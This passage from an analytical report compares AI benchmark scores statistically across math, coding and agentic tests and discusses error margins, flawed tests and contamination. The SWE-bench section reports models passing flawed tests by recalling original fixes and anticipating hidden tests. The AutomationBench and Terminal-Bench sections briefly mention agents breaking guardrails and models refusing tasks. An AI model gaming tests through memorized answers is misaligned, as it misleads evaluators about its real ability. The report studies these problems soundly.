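| GPT-6 Astra | 72% | 84% | | | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 82% | 3 | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 78% | 11 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45% | 69% | 27 | 10.6 | 2.5 |

None of the gaps among the three leaders exceeds the error. The 11-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 amounts to between four and five problems. On all 70 problems, it would be about 6 points, or 0.9 standard errors, so dropping the solved problems makes the gap much larger but adds almost no evidence that the models differ.

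These errors are somewhat too high because each score is an average over five attempts, and pairing would lower them further. If pairing reduced the error by 30%, the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 would be 1.5 standard errors. Accounting for both the repeated attempts and the pairing might make that gap reliable, but the 3-point gap between Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would still be unreliable. By the simple formula, a test of this difficulty would need about 140 problems to confirm an 11-point gap and about 1,800 to confirm a 3-point gap. Artificial Analysis also regraded all the models in November after the authors improved the grading, so the October figures may have shifted a little.

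Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight entry (although Moonshot had not yet released the weights), is reliably behind Astra, but its 16-point gap to Claude Opus 5.5 is only 1.5 standard errors. Dropping the 30 problems that every leader solved can lose information in comparisons like these, because a weaker model may well have failed some of them.

Dropping solved problems still has benefits. A tester who runs only the hard set saves 150 attempts per model, though Artificial Analysis runs all 70 problems anyway. Dropping them also gives CritPt more influence on a combined index. CritPt has a 10% weight in the Artificial Analysis index, so an 11-point gap on the hard set moves the index by 1.1 points, compared with about 0.6 on the full set. In October, the top two models on that index were 1 point apart.

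### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI also responded to rising scores with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. It had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Each comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution even though no solution is known. For example, one problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments, but there are far too many possible grids to search.

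This collection can't be used to rank models, and Epoch AI doesn't try to. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI reports no percentage scores for individual models and retires a problem once someone has solved it, because a second solution would not be a discovery. Models from different months therefore face different problems.

The highest reachable score is also unknown. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept. The maximum score on a set of 50 would then be between 30 and 45. Verifiers can also fail in the same way as answer keys. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

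Even a confirmed solution may not be the work of one model alone. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally recorded the problem as solved by AI. It recorded another problem, about a symmetry group called M23, as solved by humans, because the researchers could not separate their ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for such cases.

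Ranking models requires giving each one the same problems and the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test that does this with 68 open conjectures from problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2, and the other four models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

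A result of two to zero, in which one model solves two problems the other misses and misses none the other solves, is weak evidence that it is better. When two equally good models differ on two problems, the same model solves both half the time. If one model solves every problem the other does, it has to solve six more before the difference passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

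Repeat attempts show that Astra's two successes were not due to luck. With larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, it solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also solved three other conjectures, but only in some attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra's score therefore depends heavily on the budget, and because it counts only two successes, one more or one fewer would change it by half.

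Lean also makes the task harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof and still score zero because it ran out of money while formalizing it.

### What the recent proofs add

AI systems have recently proved far more open problems than these scores might suggest. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, so its success rate was about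 9%, or 6% counting only full solutions.

Most announcements of AI proofs don't include the number of failures, so this one is unusually informative. It is strong evidence that the model is good at mathematics, but it doesn't show how the model compares with its competitors, because no other model has attempted the same 4,000 problems with the same budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom argue for a fixed test because individual proofs, however impressive, are not a systematic study of what AI can do.

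The release also shows how much the Open Problems format leaves out. Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are concrete objects that a verifier can often check. Most of the others are general proofs, which either Lean or a human reader must check.

Open problems are also running out quickly. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers and found that 32 of the top 100, including the Riemann hypothesis, and almost a third of the top 300 had been solved in six months. At that pace, about half of a set of open problems would be solved in a year. Famous and less famous problems were solved at roughly the same rate, so test designers can't use fame to predict which problems will be hard for models.

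Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. None of the models tested by then had training data recent enough to contain the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures whose solutions appeared before a model's training data ends. Dropping the CritPt problems that every leading model solves has almost no effect on a comparison of those models. But leaving out the solved Erdős conjectures would remove the ones that some models can solve and others can't, and leave 51 that nobody had solved by the end of October.

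## Coding, from passing tests to a maintainer's approval

Programming tasks are harder to mark than FrontierMath problems because they usually have many correct solutions rather than one. Benchmarks usually run the code and check that it behaves correctly. By early 2026, the best-known benchmark of this kind no longer separated the leading models. Newer benchmarks also assess whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, and they show large gaps between some models that had looked nearly equal.

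### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, uses problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Users report such problems as "issues" on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone then proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into their code. For each problem, the model gets the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and writes its own fix.

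To grade the model's code change, evaluators run tests that fail on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The model never sees these tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

Some of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a cleaner set of 500. To select them, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems.

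By early 2026, the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other. For two models near 80% on its 500 problems, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 points, so the order of the five could easily be due to chance. Progress had also slowed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

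### Correct code that fails, and fixes that models remember

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82.

In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow, requiring details a correct solution didn't need. One issue was that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code ignored the code's type hints. The programmer who fixed it wrote a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

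In another 26 problems, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked behaviour the description left out. For example, a pull request for SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one function. The benchmark's description mentions only one, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 problems had other flaws.

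If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%, so the remaining room for improvement may have been less than 3 points rather than 19. This suggests the benchmark was closer to saturated than stagnated. The estimate is rough because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems and models can sometimes pass flawed tests.

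A model can pass a flawed test if it has memorized the original fix. The tests for one problem from Django, a framework for building websites, require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. According to GPT-5.2's written reasoning, Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and hidden tests would check the new behaviour. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one.

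OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three developers about the problems. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the original fixes. In one case, given only the problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the problem's text and the exact fix. Since developers train on much of the same public code, this contamination probably raises all the leaders' scores. Contamination makes those scores harder to interpret, whether they are close or far apart.

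The scores spread out again after OpenAI stopped reporting them. In June, Digital Applied (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is 3.7 standard errors, so the benchmark separates them. But at 95%, Fable 5 failed only 25 problems, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 whose tests OpenAI considered flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or been good at predicting what the project's developers would do. A gap that arises partly on such problems is poor evidence of a difference in programming skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed".

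### What a maintainer would reject

Even a sound set of tests leaves out much of what programmers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on test-based benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

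Every task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which are requirements that a maintainer would insist on before merging. If $b_j$ is 1 when a solution meets blocker $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $c_i$ does the same for each criterion $i$ with weight $w_i$, then

$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_j b_j\Big)\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

One failed blocker makes the whole score zero. This is all-or-nothing grading, with some extra credit for quality among the solutions that pass.

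Besides checking behaviour, the criteria require that any tests the model writes fail on the old code, since a test that passes with the bug still present is useless. Other checks limit which files a model may change and how many lines it may add, and a language model reviews the style of the code. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names a solution uses. That would deal with cases like `get_annotation`, where a correct solution fails because of a name.

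A task from a C++ project shows how working code can fail. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the standard error stream. The output is the same either way, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` prints, only the first line will move. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero.

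A careful programmer could infer this requirement from the instruction to use the function for every warning, so the test is less narrow than one that depends on the name `get_annotation`, which nobody could infer. FrontierCode relies on its task authors to judge which requirements a programmer could infer. To catch criteria that are too strict, Cognition has each author write a valid alternative solution and check that it passes.

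The score depends mostly on the blockers. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 passed 57.6% of the tasks in the full set and scored 53.8%, so its passing solutions earned about 93% of the available credit on average.

### Gaps on easy, middling and hard tasks

The first version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks. Lu and colleagues published scores for the full set, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50, and subtraction gives separate scores for the easiest 50 and the middle 50. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model at the time, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model.

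| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% | 8 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% | 27 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 1.7 |

The response curve predicts this pattern. Only the middle group separates the two models reliably, although the true errors are somewhat smaller than these because each task was run five times.

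### What all-or-nothing grading adds

Suppose each task has ten requirements. Model A meets each one 95% of the time and model B 90% of the time, and failures on different requirements are independent. With partial credit, the models score 95% and 90%. With all-or-nothing grading, a model that meets each of $k$ requirements with probability $q$ has a $q^k$ chance of passing the task. The models then score about 60% and 35%, and the gap between them grows from 5 points to 25.

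Partial credit gives slightly stronger evidence that A is better, despite the smaller gap, because it uses the result on every requirement. On 132 such tasks, the 5-point gap under partial credit is 4.9 standard errors, while the larger gap under all-or-nothing grading is 4.2. In practice, one misunderstanding often causes several failures at once, which reduces or removes this advantage. All-or-nothing grading can also be too strict. With 50 requirements per task, A would score 8% and B less than 1%, both near the bottom of the curve.

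The better argument for all-or-nothing grading is that it matches a maintainer's decision. A fix that meets nine of ten essential requirements still needs more work before anyone can merge it. The new requirements provide the extra information about the models, because two models may differ on these requirements even when both pass all the ordinary tests.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, added 43% more blockers and made the tasks larger. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a bug report mentions one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

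Cognition ran eight models on the two versions and reported each at its best reasoning effort.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
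| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top two models are nearly tied on both versions, but GPT-6 Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from within one standard error on version 1.1 to 2.4 standard errors on version 2.0. Version 2.0 therefore separates Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models from other strong models, as well as from the open-weight ones.

Something about the new tasks or criteria must be particularly hard for the weaker models, because neither greater difficulty alone nor more blockers of the same kind would explain the wider gap. If the new version were simply harder, with an equally steep response curve, the ratio between two models' odds would stay the same, but Opus 5.5's odds were 1.5 times Kimi K3's on version 1.1 and 3.9 times on version 2.0. By the $q^k$ rule, 43% more blockers of the same kind would have brought Opus 5.5 down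 to about 42% and Kimi K3 to about 31%, but Kimi K3 fell to 17.7%. The cause could be the thoroughness criteria, the size of the changes or the new security tasks, and total scores aren't enough to tell which.

Kimi K3 looks much stronger on a small test of 21 tasks, each run three times, by the developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 92% of runs and Kimi K3 in 90%. That is a difference of one run, and all three scores are near the maximum.

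### The October scores in a single harness

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition ran different models through different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, on that version. Differences between harnesses could therefore explain part of the gap between two models' scores.

Artificial Analysis ran all models on version 2.0 in its own harness, Stirrup, with three runs of each of the 132 private tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%, and the best open-weight model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%. The formula for independent scores gives these errors:

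| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% and 42% | 4 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 46% and 28% | 18 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 42% and 28% | 14 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The lead over the open-weight model is reliable, but the order of the top four isn't. Under this formula, a lead would have to be about 12 points to be reliable. Pairing the results task by task and averaging the three runs would lower that threshold to about 6 points if these tasks behave like HumanEval's, but 6 is still more than 4. Without pairing, confirming a 4-point gap would take about 1,200 tasks, or 48,000 hours of work by experienced maintainers at 40 hours per task.

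DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's scores show why results from different harnesses shouldn't go into one ranking. The model scored 19.3% in Cognition's runs and 28% in Artificial Analysis's. The two may have used different builds of the model, and some of the difference may be chance. But putting the 28% into Cognition's table would move the model from seventh place to fourth, almost level with Grok 4.7.

The same caution applies to the highest score so far, the 49.1% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is 3.6 points, or 0.6 standard errors, above Cognition's figure for Opus 5.5, so the gap would be weak evidence of progress even if both scores came from the same harness.

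### When quality reverses the order

Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the AI data company Snorkel AI, gives each model two scores on the same tasks. The basic solve rate leaves out matters of taste and design, and the "tasteful" solve rate includes them. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported these results in July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful share of basic solves |
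|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 10 points on the basic rate, and Fable 5 leads by 13 on the tasteful rate. The percentages imply a little under 90 tasks, so the basic gap is 1.4 standard errors and the tasteful gap is 2.1. The lead shifts by more than 23 points between the two rates, which is at least 2.4 standard errors and unlikely to be chance. This is the best evidence that judging quality can distinguish leading models in a way that tests of behaviour can't. But it depends on a judge's taste, and a different judge might prefer a different style of code.

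Models can also tie on quality without solving the same tasks. Later in July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 33 tasteful solves. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, and at least one succeeded on 55, so 18 tasks were solved by exactly two models and 24 by only one. Some of this variation is luck, but the identical totals don't show that the models have the same strengths.

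### MirrorCode

Most tasks in these benchmarks involve changing existing code. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, instead tests whether a model can build a whole program on its own. The model can run an existing program but can't read its source code. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, and must write a new program that produces exactly the same output.

This design avoids the problem of vague descriptions that spoiled many SWE-bench problems, because a model can run the original program when the documentation is unclear. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. Each has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI keeps about a third of them hidden so that a model can't just store the expected outputs. It grades the finished code in a separate environment without the original program, so a model can't pass by calling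 that program.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model solves a task only if its program passes every test. One of the programs to rebuild is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. *MirrorCode* estimates that a human engineer would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI. Claude Opus 4.7 did the work in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions of gotree pass 2,000 of 2,001 tests but still count as failures, because they fail one test of a rarely used command for editing dates.

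The $q^k$ rule is a poor guide to tasks this long. Under the rule, a model with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests would pass all of them only 14% of the time. But models can run the visible tests as often as they like and fix what fails. They also have to plan the structure of the whole program, and an early mistake may be hard to undo. Longer tasks therefore also test whether a model can organise a large project and keep finding its own errors. The added length doesn't test code quality, since a badly written program passes if its output is right.

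Budgets also matter. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. On the current leaderboard, each attempt can take up to seven days and use 10 billion tokens.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7 and adds that every model still failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes an estimate by Epoch AI and METR that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. MirrorCode thus shows a large difference between generations of models.

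It is much less suited to ranking the current leaders. The leaderboard uses 15 of the programs, each in two programming languages, with three attempts at each version. These 90 attempts are far from independent, because a program that is hard to rebuild in one language is probably hard in the other. A score of 56% has a standard error of 13 points if the attempts carry as much information as 15 separate tasks, and 9 points if they carry as much as 30. Even with the smaller error, a reliable lead is about 25 points when the two models' scores are treated as independent. Comparing models program by program would reduce that threshold considerably, since some programs are hard for every model.

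FrontierCS 2, a December 2026 benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has a similar problem. In each of its 48 tasks, a model gets five hours to replace the central piece of code from a published computer science paper and outperform the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reported 28 passes for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22 for GPT-6 Astra in fifth place. The 12.5-point gap is only 1.2 standard errors.

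Long tasks are also expensive to run, which limits how many a test can include. If each attempt cost as much as the gotree run, 90 attempts would cost about $22,600 per model.

Contamination is also possible on MirrorCode, because most of its programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't appear to be the main reason for success, though it may still contribute. Only three of the 25 programs are private, too few to rank models separately on code they can't have seen.

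## Multi-step tasks with tools

Many agentic tasks, such as configuring a server, analysing telescope data or moving records between office programs, take dozens or hundreds of actions. Differences between frontier models on these tasks seem to depend more on what the tasks require, and how new they are, than on their length. In October 2026, one open-weight model came first on a benchmark of long terminal tasks but far behind the leaders on a similar benchmark by the same team. The common explanation, that small differences in reliability multiply over many steps, is therefore at best part of the reason.

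### How small differences multiply

If every step of a task must succeed and failures are independent, the $q^k$ rule applies to steps as it did to the requirements of a coding task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps 37% of the time, while a model at 98% completes them 13% of the time. The table compares these two models on tests of 100 tasks each, using the formula for independent scores.

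| Steps per task | Model at 99% per step | Model at 98% per step | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 23.3 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Longer tasks separate the two models better partly because they move both towards the middle of the response curve. Under these assumptions, the gap in ability also grows, from 0.70 logits on one step to 1.33 on 100 steps. At 500 steps, both models nearly always fail, so the test is too hard to separate them.

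Grading every step separately would give stronger evidence, as partial credit does on coding tasks. Over the 10,000 steps in a hundred 100-step tasks, the 1-point gap would be 5.8 standard errors. But few long tasks have a right answer for every step, so testers usually grade only the final result.

### Repaired errors and repeated failures

Agents can often correct their mistakes, as they do on MirrorCode. If both models in the example fixed 90% of their errors, they would complete 90% and 82% of the 100-step tasks, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to 9.

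Models can also score differently because some fix more of their own errors. Suppose two models each get 99% of steps right on the first try, and any unfixed error fails the task. On 100-step tasks, a model that fixes 90% of its errors would complete about 90% of the tasks, while one that fixes half would complete about 61%. Success on long tasks may therefore depend more on recovering from mistakes than on avoiding them.

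Most of GPT-5's failures on longer tasks seem to come from particular tasks it can't do, not from random slips. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts (METR's usual number) would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks.

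Occasional mistakes may matter more on longer tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. It solved only 4 of them reliably and the other 10 inconsistently.

The harness also affects these results. It can hide a model's errors by rerunning failed commands, or cause failures by setting a short time limit. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported testing five models in an old and a new harness. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one, and the other three did not. Changing the harness can therefore help some models more than others and change their ranking.

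### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how success depends on task length. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it would complete half the tasks. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

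To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals to do it under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it has no such times, it uses an estimate. The suite introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each model attempts every task several times, and METR then fits the curve

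$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $t$ the human time for the task, $h$ the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve.

The first four estimates below date from January 2026, before a correction in March that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
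| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the figures for Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

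These intervals are too wide to rank models of similar ability. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.5 was 0.8 standard errors ahead of GPT-5, but 8.6 ahead of GPT-4. A paired comparison would reduce the standard errors.

A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.

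The human times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It thinks that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it is very unsure of the figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28 to 47%. These errors shift all the models' horizons in roughly the same direction, so they affect the horizon lengths more than the models' ranking. In the same analysis, the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation.

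Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls estimates above that length unreliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the new suite has much longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 46 hours by Astra's release in September, so Astra's result fits the trend.

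All of these tasks are self-contained, and a program can check their results. Horizons on ordinary work may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures for work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the METR-scale estimates from another index, so the exact ratios are doubtful.

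### What the horizons imply about multiplying errors

METR's data can test the argument that errors multiply. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take 3.9 hours. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 puts 80% success at only a little over one hour. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would if the risk were constant.

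Part of this mismatch comes from occasional failures on very short tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours, much closer to the 2.9 hours that a constant risk of failure would predict.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clearer exception in the results of 26 models. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. A task fifteen times as long should bring many more chances to fail, so length can't be what makes a task hard in this range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the human time.

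There is also the question of whether longer tasks widen the gap between models. METR found that a single steepness $\beta$ for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate one for each. In that case, the gap between models A and B in logits is

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{h_A}{h_B}$$

The task length $t$ doesn't appear, so the gap is the same on short and long tasks. Long tasks would then separate strong models only because they are hard enough to put those models near the middle of the curve, and any other equally hard task would separate them just as well. A curve based on risk that builds up over time fitted METR's data about as well as its standard curve, so this isn't conclusive, but the data don't require long tasks to magnify differences between models.

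### Customer service and office software

In τ-bench, a series of tests from the company Sierra, a language model plays a customer and the agent has to handle the request. The agent looks up and changes records in a database while following company rules. The second version includes telecoms support, where the customer also has to take actions, such as changing a setting on a phone.

OpenAI reported a score of 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on this telecoms test in December 2025, which left almost no room for improvement. Artificial Analysis now lists both τ²-Bench Telecom and a later banking test, τ³-Banking, as legacy evaluations, and neither was still in its main index by October 2026. Testers sometimes retire benchmarks for reasons other than being too easy, so the retirement of τ³-Banking doesn't by itself mean that models had mastered it.

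AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks in which an agent automates work across office programs. A task earns no credit if the agent breaks a guardrail, which is a rule against a particular action, even if it achieves the objective. A model that completes fewer tasks can therefore score higher. Suppose model A completes 90% of tasks but breaks a guardrail on 20%, while model B completes 80% and breaks one on 5%. If completion and violations are independent, A scores 72% and B scores 76%.

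The best AutomationBench score in October was 78%, by Gemini 4 Argon, which Artificial Analysis ranked only sixth on its overall index. The test is large enough that a lead of about 4.5 points near that score is reliable, whereas the lead must be about 16 points on a test of 70 tasks with scores near 60%. This makes AutomationBench much better for ranking close competitors than the terminal benchmarks, at least until scores get nearer to 100%.

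### Terminal-Bench and its five versions

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer's command line and a job to do, such as repairing a program or configuring a system. Tests then check the result. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists the versions so far:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
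| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Fixes to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New tasks in more fields |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | Eight tasks removed, others revised |

Some of these changes had little to do with better models. One task in version 1.0 was to download a YouTube video, but YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next (Terminal-Bench, 2025). The fixes in version 2.1 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score in the Claude Code harness by 12.1%, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), so faulty tasks had made the model look weaker than it was.

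Rising scores were the main reason for version 3.0. The leading models had scored below 65% on version 2.0, as the paper *Terminal-Bench* reported, but Claude Fable 5 reached 83.8% on version 2.1. The Terminal-Bench team compared two Claude models on the old and new tasks:

| Version | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
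| 2.1 | 83.8% | 78.9% | 4.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3.0 | 33.8% | 21.1% | 12.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The wider gap is partly due to position on the response curve, but the odds ratio grew too. Longer tasks could explain this growth if they magnify differences between models, but so could faulty tasks. If a tenth of the tasks in version 2.1 were impossible to pass, the two models would have solved 93% and 88% of the others, and their odds on those would already differ by a factor of 1.9. That many faulty tasks is quite plausible, since 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had needed fixing.

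For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed two tasks because every recent model it considered had solved them in all five attempts. It removed six others for reasons such as solutions being public or models refusing to do the work. It also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, so models now rarely run out of time.

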